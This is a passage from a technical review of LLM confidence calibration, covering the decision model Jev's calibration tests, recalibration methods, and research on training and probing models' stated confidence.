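Small samples inflate the second figure somewhat. A bin with ten examples will rarely contain exactly the expected number of failures, so even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero. Guo and colleagues estimated that such a model's median ECE on these benchmarks would be 0.074. On 24 of the 31, Jev's ECE was above the 95th percentile of what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance.

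Jev's probabilities were again at the wrong level. Its average probability missed the true failure rate by a median of 12.5 percentage points, although it separated failures from successes well, with a median AUROC of 0.886. Many of the labels came from other language models, which can be wrong, but Jev's error was also larger than expected by chance on six of the eight benchmarks with validated labels.

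#### Bank messages and a fair die

Islam tested Jev on a task close to the ticket example, sorting 1,232 messages from bank customers into 77 types. Jev's average confidence was 88.1%, but only 79.5% of its answers were right. The ECE was 0.086, which equals the gap between those two figures, so confidence must have been too high in practically every bin. Confidence was most reliable at the top of the scale. Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Among answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right.

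The result seems reliable, because Deußer and colleagues got nearly the same one on 3,076 messages from the same dataset, with an accuracy of 79.7% and an ECE of 0.087.

Islam cites a developer's GitHub post about a test in which Jev predicted 400 rolls of a fair die. Jev picked face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, when every face should have had a probability of one sixth. It was right 19.0% of the time, which is about what guessing achieves. The test shows that Jev can be very confident with no evidence, but because it repeated one artificial question, it doesn't show how often Jev makes such errors in ordinary use.

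The same thing happened on a more realistic task. In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) generated support tickets whose priority followed from a written rule, then deleted the line with the customer's service tier so that two priority levels fitted equally well. Jev still gave the level it rated most likely an average probability of 0.89. Three Kev models given the same tickets split their probability between the two levels.

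### Too confident on some tasks, too cautious on others

On complete tickets, Sharma and colleagues instead found that Jev was underconfident on every question in their main set. They found it overconfident on another task, judging the intent behind messages to a chatbot.

Deußer and colleagues give the best account of why the direction changes. They tested Jev on 37 public datasets and separated the results by question type.

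On Choice questions, Jev was overconfident on 20 of 22 datasets, though usually only a little. The ECE over all 279,925 answers was 0.028. The overconfidence may be partly because the confidence in a Choice answer is the highest of several estimates, and picking the highest favours estimates that happen to be too high. The calibration errors were also largest where accuracy was lowest. Easy datasets limit overconfidence, because if 99% of answers are right, average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

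On eight datasets with one yes/no question per text, Jev's probabilities of yes were slightly too low on average. They averaged 46.5%, while 51.8% of the correct answers were yes. When a request asked about many labels at once, such as 28 emotions, the probabilities were much too high, averaging 20.9% when only 4.1% of the correct answers were yes. Jev answers each question separately, so it cannot account for the fact that a text usually expresses only one or two emotions.

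Missing base rates probably explain much of the crash and misbehaviour results too. A text about one crash doesn't include the share of other crashes that involved a sleeping driver. Unless the user puts that share in the request, Jev has to rely on what it learned in training.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of confidence. In the crash test, Jev gave "yes" 4.8% instead of 2.7%, which looks overconfident if confidence means the probability of "yes". The same error meant that it gave "no", which was nearly always the right answer, 95.2% instead of 97.3%. Measured by confidence in the chosen answer, as in the banking test, Jev was mostly underconfident.

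Label quality also affects measured calibration. Among the Choice datasets, Jev's ECE was highest (0.279) on messages whose emotion labels came from hashtags. When a hashtag is misleading, a confident, correct answer counts as an error. The rule-based labels in *TypedBench* don't have this problem, which may partly explain why Jev looked underconfident there.

None of this explains the die or the deleted tier, where the text didn't settle the answer. A possible explanation is that Choice probabilities measure how well each option fits compared with the others, rather than how often it would be true. In a study of simulated populations that Tang and Zheng reviewed, asking a separate yes/no question for each option and rescaling the answers to add up to one gave much better calibration than asking a single Choice question.

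#### Compared with ordinary letter scores

Deußer and colleagues sent the same requests to Qwen3.8-27B, which had not been trained for decisions, and read its letter scores. Over 33 datasets, the average ECE was 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for Qwen and 0.184 for a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B. Jev was better calibrated than Qwen when all Choice answers were pooled (0.028 against 0.063), mainly because of a few large multilingual datasets. Jev was also more accurate than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets.

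On the simple average, TypeSafe's calibration training has no visible advantage over reading token probabilities from a good open model. The comparison can't isolate the effect of that training, because nobody outside the company knows what Jev's probabilities looked like before training.

### When zero appears

Two of these tests seem to contradict each other about whether Jev ever gives a probability of zero. Rafe and Das checked 2.4 million answers and never found one. Every value was a multiple of 0.01, from 0.01 to 1.00. Islam found that Jev gave the correct type of bank message a probability of exactly zero in 6.2% of cases.

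The difference comes from the type of question. The 2.4 million answers were all to yes/no questions, while the bank messages used a Choice with 77 options. Choice probabilities can't all have a minimum of 0.01, because 41% of the winning options had a probability of 1.0. The probabilities in a Choice add up to one, so that minimum would give the 76 losing options at least 0.76 in total and leave the winner at most 0.24. The recorded examples from Jevals also show losing options at 0.00, in both Choice and Score questions.

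Some of these zeros may be small probabilities that Jev rounded down, but the user can't recover the lost digits. Sharma and colleagues treated anything below 0.0001 as 0.0001 to keep the log loss finite. Falling back on Jev's second choice wouldn't help in these cases either, because the correct option is tied at zero with dozens of others.

The minimum of 0.01 for yes/no questions causes a different problem. If fewer than 1% of accounts mention a factor, Jev's average probability for it has to be too high. Jev classified about 0.12% of crash accounts as mentioning pregnancy, but its average probability was 1.18%. Accounts at the minimum contributed four-fifths of that average.

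### Repairing the probabilities

A user can't retrain Jev, but can adjust its finished probabilities with labelled examples. The tests used three methods.

Temperature scaling works on any number of options. Jev doesn't return its scores, so the user applies the temperature $T$ to the probabilities, which has the same effect:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more moderate, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. A probability of zero stays zero at any temperature, so if one option has 1.0 and the others have zero, nothing changes.

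Platt scaling adds a second number. For a yes/no question, it uses the same formula that Rafe and Das used to measure miscalibration, solved for $q$:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\ln\frac{p}{1-p})}}$$

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling where $a = 0$ and $b = 1/T$. It leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a model's overall bias toward yes. Platt scaling can correct this bias because $a$ shifts every probability in the same direction.

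Take a crash account where Jev gives "the driver fell asleep" a probability of 0.30. The log-odds are $\ln(0.30/0.70) = -0.85$. Multiplying by the slope of 1.63 gives −1.38, and adding the intercept of −0.82 gives −2.20. Converted back to a probability, this is 0.10. The same two numbers adjust other probabilities as follows:

| Jev's probability | After adjustment |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 |
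| 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 |

The adjustment lowers probabilities below about 0.79 and raises those above it. It moves a probability of 0.60 below 0.5, so anyone who uses 0.5 as the threshold gets a no instead of a yes.

Isotonic regression replaces each probability with the observed frequency of correct answers, without assuming a formula. Where that frequency would fall as the probability rises, it merges neighbouring groups. Suppose Jev assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to equal numbers of tickets, and its answers are right 50%, 40% and 90% of the time. The frequency falls between the first two groups, so the method merges them and gives both 0.45. The third group gets 0.90.

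#### How many labels

Rafe and Das fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on half of the labelled accounts and tested them on the other half, repeating this 50 times. Both methods cut the ECE from 0.0231 to 0.0069. On the test half, the slope was 0.97 after Platt scaling, close to the ideal of 1, but 0.77 after isotonic regression, which means the new probabilities were too extreme. This is probably mild overfitting, because isotonic regression can follow chance patterns in the data more closely than Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers.

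Fitting a single temperature takes very few labels. In the banking test, 50 labelled messages cut the median ECE on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and 400 cut it only to 0.058. More labels hardly help because a single temperature can't correct errors that vary along the probability scale.

Rare events require much more labelling. Rafe and Das fitted a separate Platt adjustment only for questions with at least 20 positive labels, which left out 5 of the 16. If a factor appears in 0.2% of accounts, a random sample would need about 10,000 accounts to contain 20 examples. Sampling by Jev's own probabilities considerably reduces this work. All the labelling took about 3.4 hours per coder at the median speed.

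Users who only need a yes-or-no answer can fit a threshold instead. Guo and colleagues did this with ten labels per benchmark, and the median F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, rose from 0.706 to 0.793. But on the benchmarks with validated labels, the fitted threshold did slightly worse than a threshold of 0.5.

#### Fitted values don't travel well

A temperature fitted on one task can make Jev's probabilities worse on another. Jev's confidence was too high on the bank messages, which need a temperature above 1, while every question in the main part of *TypedBench* needed one below 1. Tang and Zheng, who used Jev to judge other models' answers, also found that temperatures fitted on small samples didn't carry over reliably even to new examples of the same task.

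Adjusting each question separately is safer if there are enough labels. In the crash test, this improved the probabilities for 10 of the 11 questions with enough labels, and the median ECE fell from 0.026 to 0.003. The exception was the question about vehicle defects, whose ECE rose slightly. Jev had missed almost half of the accounts that mentioned a defect, and adjusting the probabilities can't add evidence that Jev didn't pick up.

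Guo and colleagues also tried a standard method that needs no labels and instead estimates the failure rate from the model's own probabilities. It lowered the F1 score to between 0.571 and 0.690. Jev's probabilities evidently don't contain enough information to estimate how far off they are.

### The audit of the first 28 papers

Tang and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv on 24 and 25 September 2026 for papers on Jev and typed decision models. They found 29 from the previous week, excluded one that mentioned Jev only in a web address, and read the other 28 in full. For each paper they recorded the models it compared, its results, and how it handled statistics and calibration. They used language models to help extract the data, and a separate pass checked every number in the review's tables and findings against the papers.

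Their main finding is that returning typed probabilities has not yet shown an accuracy advantage of its own. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 did not compare it with the token probabilities of an ordinary language model. When these papers compared Jev with other models, the other models had to write their answers, so any advantage could have come from the model, its training or the readout. Five papers, including Yu and Yao's and Zhou and colleagues', made that comparison, and none found a clear advantage for the typed readout. Jev's clearest gains were in speed and cost.

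Several claims that Jev matched stronger models came from tests that nearly every model passed. In one, Jev and five configurations of other models all scored 100 out of 100. On harder tests, Jev usually scored lower than the stronger models.

Calibration varied so much between tasks that Tang and Zheng recommend checking it for every model and workload. Their 14-item checklist also includes repeated runs, thresholds fitted on separate data, and a baseline that uses token probabilities. Many of the 27 papers would have failed it; for example, 12 reported neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results.

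Repeated runs matter because Jev isn't fully deterministic. In one study, 4 of 510 answers changed when the researchers sent identical requests again. The audit covers only nine days and essentially one version of Jev, and many of the papers may change before publication.

### Tests since October

Jev may have been trained on the public datasets used to test it. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev did better on the calculation questions in MMLU, a large set of exam questions, than on the rest (94.3% against 91.3%), although TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness. Both open models did worse on the calculation questions than on the rest. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev saw these questions during training, but they can't confirm it.

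*TypedBench*, from October, avoids the problem by generating new tickets, emails and log entries for every test. It also divides each ECE by the value that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same number of examples. This ratio was above 1 for almost every combination of model and question, and was often several times that. Even so, Jev's confidence was the best or tied for the best at ranking Jev's errors on every question in the main set.

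*General Decision Models* (2026), also from October, compared Jev with open decision models on 11,257 examples from 36 datasets.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 78.4% | 0.053 | 0.287 |
| SII-Decision-27B | 79.2% | 0.015 | 0.279 |
| SII-Decision-4B | 71.9% | 0.084 | 0.383 |
| Intern-Decision-4B | 70.7% | 0.015 | 0.399 |

The best open model was slightly more accurate than Jev and had less than a third of Jev's calibration error. The benchmark's developers also built the two SII-Decision models, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Intern-Decision-4B had the same low ECE as the best model but the worst Brier score of the four, because it was less accurate and separated easy cases from hard ones less well. *GLiDE* (2026), a decision model from November that learned from models that reason in text, measures calibration with ECE. By ECE alone,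 Intern-Decision-4B would look better than Jev.

All the tests of Jev that name a version, including *TypedBench*, used version 1.13. They don't show whether TypeSafe has improved the probabilities since September, or whether a temperature fitted on 1.13 would suit a later version.

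## Why stated confidence goes wrong, and what training repairs

Jev returns a probability with every answer, but an ordinary chatbot has to write one as text.

Suppose a model has just written "Billing" and its next token will be its confidence. The language-model head might give a probability of 0.45 to "95", 0.35 to "90" and 0.20 to "60". Software that always picks the most probable token will write 95. It would also write 95 if the probabilities were 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so the written number leaves out some information about the model's uncertainty. The probabilities depend on what the model learned in training.

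### What shapes the number

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models stated their confidence in multiples of 5, mostly between 80% and 100%. They suggested that models may be imitating how people talk about confidence, because people often use similarly high, round numbers in the text models are trained on.

The quality of stated confidence also depends on the scale in the prompt. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models the same questions with different confidence scales. They measured how well the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, adjusted for task difficulty, where 1 is ideal. Every model did better with a scale of 0 to 20 than with 0 to 100, though the gain was small for GPT-5.2 (0.95 against 0.92). With a scale of 60 to 100, GPT-5.2 fell to 0.69, because the models kept writing numbers near 100 instead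 of spreading them over the new range. When the prompt asked for a number from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's numbers were well outside those limits. A model that converted an internal probability to the scale in the prompt would have handled these changes much better.

A language model may express its uncertainty more accurately in words than in percentages. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to state its confidence as a percentage on five datasets, and its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.277. When they asked it to express its uncertainty in its own words and had GPT-4o convert the phrases into percentages, the error fell to 0.191. GPT-4o's own knowledge of the subjects may have influenced its conversions, so the model's wording may not account for all of the improvement.

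Companies then use reward models to train chatbots to give replies that people prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs of replies that were identical except for the stated confidence. All the reward models were biased towards high confidence, to varying degrees. A chatbot trained with such a model can raise its score by stating higher confidence, and the chatbots trained this way were overconfident on all five datasets.

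Training a model only on whether its answers are correct can make its stated confidence useless. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way to reason about HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the trained model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get the same ECE and AUROC by writing 100% after every answer. On six unfamiliar datasets, training raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

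### Few numbers, mostly high

Dai and Wang also measured how models use the ordinary scale of 0 to 100, testing them on 3,136 questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

| Model | Most common number | Share of answers with the three most common numbers | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42% of answers) | 85% | 81% | 0.08 | 0.88 |
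| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 79% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 72% | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 68% | 0.17 | 0.74 |

No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 79% of the time when it wrote 100. Still, the AUROCs show that stated confidence from large models can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, even with so few numbers in use.

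Small models are much worse at this. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on science questions and common misconceptions. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to the high confidence that all the models stated. Below 2 billion parameters, AUROCs were close to 0.5, and the highest in the study was only 0.66.

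Shen's results also show how much recalibration can repair. Gemma3-1B got 25.5% of the science questions right and had an ECE of 0.687. If every stated number is above 0.5 and accuracy is 25.5%, temperature scaling can't bring the ECE below 0.245, because it never moves a number across 0.5. The best temperature reduced it to 0.262. Platt scaling, which doesn't have this limit, reduced it to 0.030. But the AUROC was still 0.516, so the recalibrated confidence reflected the model's low accuracy but was almost no help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Llama 3.2-1B had a more basic problem, because it followed the requested format in only 28% of its replies.

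### Earlier findings that seem to disagree

Research on stated confidence began with *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), which fine-tuned GPT-3 to give a probability with its answers to elementary mathematics problems. The paper used mathematics because the problems that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so the model couldn't succeed by imitating human expressions of doubt. The training target was the model's average accuracy on similar questions. The stated probabilities remained reasonably well calibrated when the types of question changed, and GPT-3's token probabilities didn't fully explain them.

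A year later, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude without any such training. On three sets of questions, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the ECE. Within weeks, Xiong and colleagues published less favourable results. The average ECE of stated confidence was above 0.377 for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, an early open chatbot.

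The two results are compatible, because stated confidence can be poorly calibrated and still be better than token probabilities. Terranova and colleagues more recently found that token probabilities were the better calibrated, which is harder to reconcile with Tian's result. One difference is that they used smaller open models and multiple-choice questions, while Tian's tests included trivia questions with free-text answers, for which token probabilities are less useful.

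Training on people's preferences also seems to make token probabilities too extreme, which a single temperature can largely correct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) needed a temperature of 4.1 to calibrate GPT-4o's answers to four-option questions. If GPT-4o gives one option 0.99 and splits the rest evenly, this temperature lowers the 0.99 to 0.57. The corrected probabilities had an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. The uncorrected probabilities would have scored poorly on ECE, although they ranked the answers just as well.

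Stated confidence from the largest models has improved since then. GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.08 is far below the early averages, although the questions were different and part of the gain comes from higher accuracy. Higher accuracy alone can't explain its AUROC of 0.88. The preference for round numbers has hardly changed, as 94% of GPT-5.2's confidence values were multiples of 5.

### What lies behind the number

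The earlier finding that a model represents its confidence before it writes a number suggests that the number isn't pure imitation. Kumaran and colleagues looked for further evidence in a model's decisions about whether to answer.

Researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the calibrated token probability of each answer, then showed the model its own answer in a separate prompt and asked for its confidence on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

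Token probabilities strongly predicted which questions a model would skip. Stated confidence improved the prediction further in all four models, even after accounting for question difficulty. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.3 to 0.4), so stated confidence must reflect something that the answer's token probability doesn't. That extra information helped predict what the model would do, but stated confidence was worse than token probability at identifying right answers.

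The causal part of the study used Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter open model. The researchers averaged its hidden states over 25 questions that it had answered with high confidence and subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of these at the strongest subtraction and 7.0% at the strongest addition, which is good evidence that the hidden states control abstention. However, the researchers had chosen the 50 questions by comparing the token probabilities of answering and abstaining, so the intervention didn't test stated confidence, for which the evidence is only a correlation.

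In another experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not switch from answering to abstaining at the threshold itself. With a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its calibrated confidence was 80%.

They also trained linear probes on Gemma's hidden states just before its answer. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence, and most of what they explained in one measure was independent of the other. Both measures therefore seem to reflect part of the information in the same hidden states. On these questions, a probe for correctness did slightly worse than the token probabilities themselves, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.62.

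In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined what changes inside a model when training improves its stated confidence. They applied the language-model head to each layer's hidden state at the point where the model writes its confidence, to see which number that layer would produce. Before training, the last layers produced high numbers for right and wrong answers alike. After training, they produced lower numbers for many wrong answers, though the hidden states as a whole changed little.

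Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had. The small change in the hidden states fits that view, but their plots don't prove it, because a model that has learned to use more of the scale will show a more orderly pattern at this point whether or not the signal existed before.

ECE improved from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 35.8%. A constant confidence of 0.358 would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned to do more than lower its confidence on every answer.

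### Scoring every number the model could write

Li and colleagues built ConfTuner to train stated confidence directly. The model answers a question, and the software reads the probability $q_i$ of each whole percentage $i$ at the point where the model would write one. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

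This is the average Brier score the model would get if it picked its percentage at random according to these probabilities. They call it the tokenized Brier score and prove that its average is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to the true chance that the answer is right. If two-thirds of similar answers are right, that percentage is 67.

ConfTuner needs only a label for whether each answer was right, and its penalty depends on numerical distance. Ordinary fine-tuning would need a target percentage for every answer, and it would penalise a model equally for writing 79 or 10 when the target was 80.

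Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one response each, which took four minutes on four graphics processors. On other HotpotQA questions, the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.480 to 0.041 and its AUROC rose from 0.688 to 0.738. The improvement partly carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. With "high", "medium" or "low" in place of a percentage, the average AUROC over five datasets rose from 0.572 before training to 0.651 after.

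The Llama model was also trained to judge GPT-4o's answers, without access to GPT-4o's hidden states. Its estimates were better calibrated than GPT-4o's own stated confidence (average ECE 0.097 against 0.164) and better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.628 against 0.595). In this case, training on labelled answers helped more than having produced the answers.

### Rewarding honest confidence

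A model that reasons in text before answering writes its confidence at the end of a long response, and the reasoning itself can affect both the answer and the number. Damani and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning on the whole response. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and is unrelated to TypeSafe's RLCD. With $q$ as the stated confidence and $y$ as before, the reward is

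$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals $p$. The first term grows with $p$, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases the reward.

The separate reward for correctness is necessary because a model rewarded only for a low Brier score could get the maximum reward by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the log loss would bring the problem back, even with the correctness reward, because the log loss has no upper limit. If the model's best answer had a 50% chance of being right, giving it with 50% confidence would get an average reward of 0.50 for correctness minus 0.69 for log loss, or −0.19. A wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0. The wrong answer would get the higher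 reward whenever the best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so that the model would often face questions it couldn't answer reliably. The model reasoned and answered, then wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and a numerical confidence. ECE fell to 0.03, from 0.53 for the original model, while training on correctness alone gave 0.37. AUROC rose to 0.69. Accuracy was 62.1%, less than a percentage point below the model trained on correctness alone.

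Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the written analysis, its ECE was still only 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the other model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Guo and colleagues used a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is the stated confidence. This is the same reward written differently, since $1-(1-p)^2 = 2p-p^2$. Their low ECE of 0.049 is therefore a second success for the same method.

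### Numbers the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. Wang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 0.5, showed why this slows the repair. If the model writes confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that value's score is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

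where $u_i$ is the expected reward for writing $i$ and $\bar u$ is the average over all values. A value that the model hardly ever writes has a tiny $\pi_i$, so training barely makes it more likely, however good it would be.

Suppose the model gets a question right half the time. If it writes 0.95 in 98% of its responses and 0.50 in the other 2%, the slope for 0.50 is 0.004. If it wrote each value half the time, the slope would be 0.051, about 13 times as large. ConfTuner computes its loss over all 101 percentages, not just the ones the model writes, but its slope contains the same factor. This may be one reason ConfTuner works much less well on some models than on others.

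When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics problems, the model still used only a few numbers to state its confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. During training, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The final model still had a higher average AUROC than the original on eight mathematics benchmarks (0.82 against 0.72), so it did improve, though the narrow range of numbers limited how much.

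Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6. Because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, fine-tuning uses equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns to state low confidence from its wrong responses, but it learns its reasoning only from the right ones.

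Applying CalibSFT before RLCR lowered ECE on the mathematics benchmarks from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. CalibSFT also improved four other reinforcement learning methods.

### Errors on new subjects

The next table gives ECE before and after training, on the kind of question used for training and on new datasets. The figures for new datasets are averages.

| Method | Model | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | New, before | New, after |
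|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| ConfTuner | Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| ConfTuner | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| RLCR (Damani and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| RLCR (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

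Training reduced the error on new datasets in every row, but average errors of 0.13 to 0.31 remained. In every row except ConfTuner's Qwen2.5-7B, the remaining error was at least twice as large on new datasets as on familiar ones. A model with an ECE of 0.03 on its developer's test questions could therefore be off by 20 percentage points on a user's questions.

The averages also include cases where training did almost nothing. ConfTuner lowered Llama's ECE from 0.190 to 0.039 on trivia, which tests factual knowledge as HotpotQA does, but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on questions that require an unstated strategy. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on school mathematics stayed at 0.130. Qwen's size doesn't seem to explain its poor results with ConfTuner, because RLCR worked well on the base version of the same model, using ten times as many training questions.

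Discrimination can get worse even as calibration improves. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning cut the ECE on new subjects from 0.469 to 0.255, but lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model had learned to state lower confidence without learning which of its answers warranted it. Adding RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.713.

The fine-tuning can also lower accuracy. Damani and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a model on analyses of uncertainty written by another model before applying RLCR. This gave the best calibration in their mathematics experiment, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone.

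### Spreading confidence over several answers

A model trained on one confidence number at a time can still be confident in answers that contradict each other. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to the same question and added up the average confidence in each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other datasets.

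In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) instead asked models to list the possible answers and give them probabilities that add up to 1. For open-ended questions, the list includes "None of the above" to cover answers the model didn't list. For the ticket, the model might write 70% for billing, 20% for technical support and 10% for sales. The software then returns the most probable answer and its probability.

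Changing only the prompt made a large difference. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's ECE fell from 0.263 when it stated a single number to 0.136 with the new prompt, and its AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.76. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, ECE fell from 0.425 to 0.202. Accuracy hardly changed. These gains required no labels or access to hidden states, so much of the usual error in stated confidence must come from asking for a single number.

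Wang, Ma and Liu then trained models with the RLCR reward and a penalty of −1 for any list that didn't add up to 1. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.180 when trained to give lists and 0.318 when trained to give single numbers. The untrained model with the list prompt was better calibrated than the single-number model, with an ECE of 0.202. Training lowered the ECE of the lists more on open-ended questions, from 0.331 to 0.093.

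The method depends on the model producing the plausible answers, and Wang, Ma and Liu report that it works less well when these are hard to predict. Without "None of the above", Qwen3-4B's ECE on open-ended questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501, because the model had to divide all its confidence among the few answers it had listed. Using software instead of the model to rescale the numbers to add up to 1 lowered the ECE on multiple-choice questions further, to 0.145. But it also lowered the AUROC, from 0.670 to 0.645 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.681 to 0.636 on open-ended ones.

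## Experiments comparing internal readouts with stated confidence

Better prompts and extra training can improve a model's stated confidence. A developer with access to the model's hidden states can train a probe on them and use its output instead. Several experiments since 2025 have scored probes and stated confidence on the same answers.

These experiments build on evidence that hidden states contain usable information about errors. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a head to predict whether a model knows the answer to a question, before the model proposes one. The head did well on questions like those it was trained on, but it was poorly calibrated on new tasks. The researchers also showed models their own answers, asked whether each was true, and read the probability of the token for "true". This method, known as P(True), needs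 no trained head.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. The classifier averaged 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the language model. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) found that hidden states sometimes indicate the right answer even when the model repeatedly generates a wrong one.

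The information could still be too faint, or too specific to one dataset, for a probe to give better probabilities than the model writes.

### Probes on language-model judges

Many developers use a language model as a judge to decide which of two replies is better. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to estimate the chance that a verdict is right: a confidence from 0 to 100 that the judge writes after its verdict, the agreement among ten samples, and a trained linear probe.

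The six judges in their main test were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, a Qwen model with 32 billion, and a version of each fine-tuned for judging. The probe takes the last token's hidden state from a layer near the middle of the model. They trained it with the Brier score on 4,000 verdicts, half about which reply was correct and half about which reply people preferred. The label was whether the judge had picked the right reply.

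The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the six judges. The first two test sets come from the same collection as the training data, and the probes were not trained on any data from the other two.

| Test set | Stated confidence | Agreement among 10 samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, familiar | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.042 |
| Human preference, familiar | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
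| JudgeBench, new | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench, new | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.129 |

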